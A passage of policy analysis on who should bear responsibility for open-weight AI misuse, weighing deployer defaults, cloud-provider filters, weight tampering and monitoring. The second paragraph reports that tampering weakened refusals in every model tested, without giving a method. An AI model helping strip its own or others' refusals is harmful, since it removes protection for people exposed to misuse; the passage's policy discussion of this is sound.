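Several of these positions depend on whether deployers change default settings and follow advice. If most of them read the model card and build the checks it recommends, good documentation and clear duties for deployers may be enough, as Buytaert's approach requires. If most keep the defaults, whoever sets those defaults largely decides how much protection there is. That would favour putting duties on cloud companies, which can switch a filter on for everyone. Such duties would help less with downloaded weights, which usually come with no filter. No study has measured how deployers behave, though the research on licences suggests that restrictions often fail to reach them.

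The durability of safeguards inside the weights matters most to Buytaert's argument with Özcan and colleagues. In the largest recent test, tampering weakened the refusals of every model, which strengthens the case for withholding a dangerous model. The result also makes it harder to blame a developer for failing to build refusals that nobody could remove, so the developer's responsibility has to rest on the decision to publish. If filtering dangerous material out of the training data proves more durable, a developer could do much of its duty before release and still publish the weights, and the two sides would have less to disagree about.

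The parties also differ in what misuse they can see. Only the deployer can examine the traffic on a self-run system, which helps if the deployer is a careless bank that wants to improve, but not if the deployer is the one causing harm. Partnership on AI still asks developers to watch public forums and collect reports from users. This can reveal altered models that people share openly, which hubs can act on, but not what someone does in private with a downloaded copy. The remaining defences against private misuse are the developer's choices before release and measures outside AI, such as the stricter screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues recommend.
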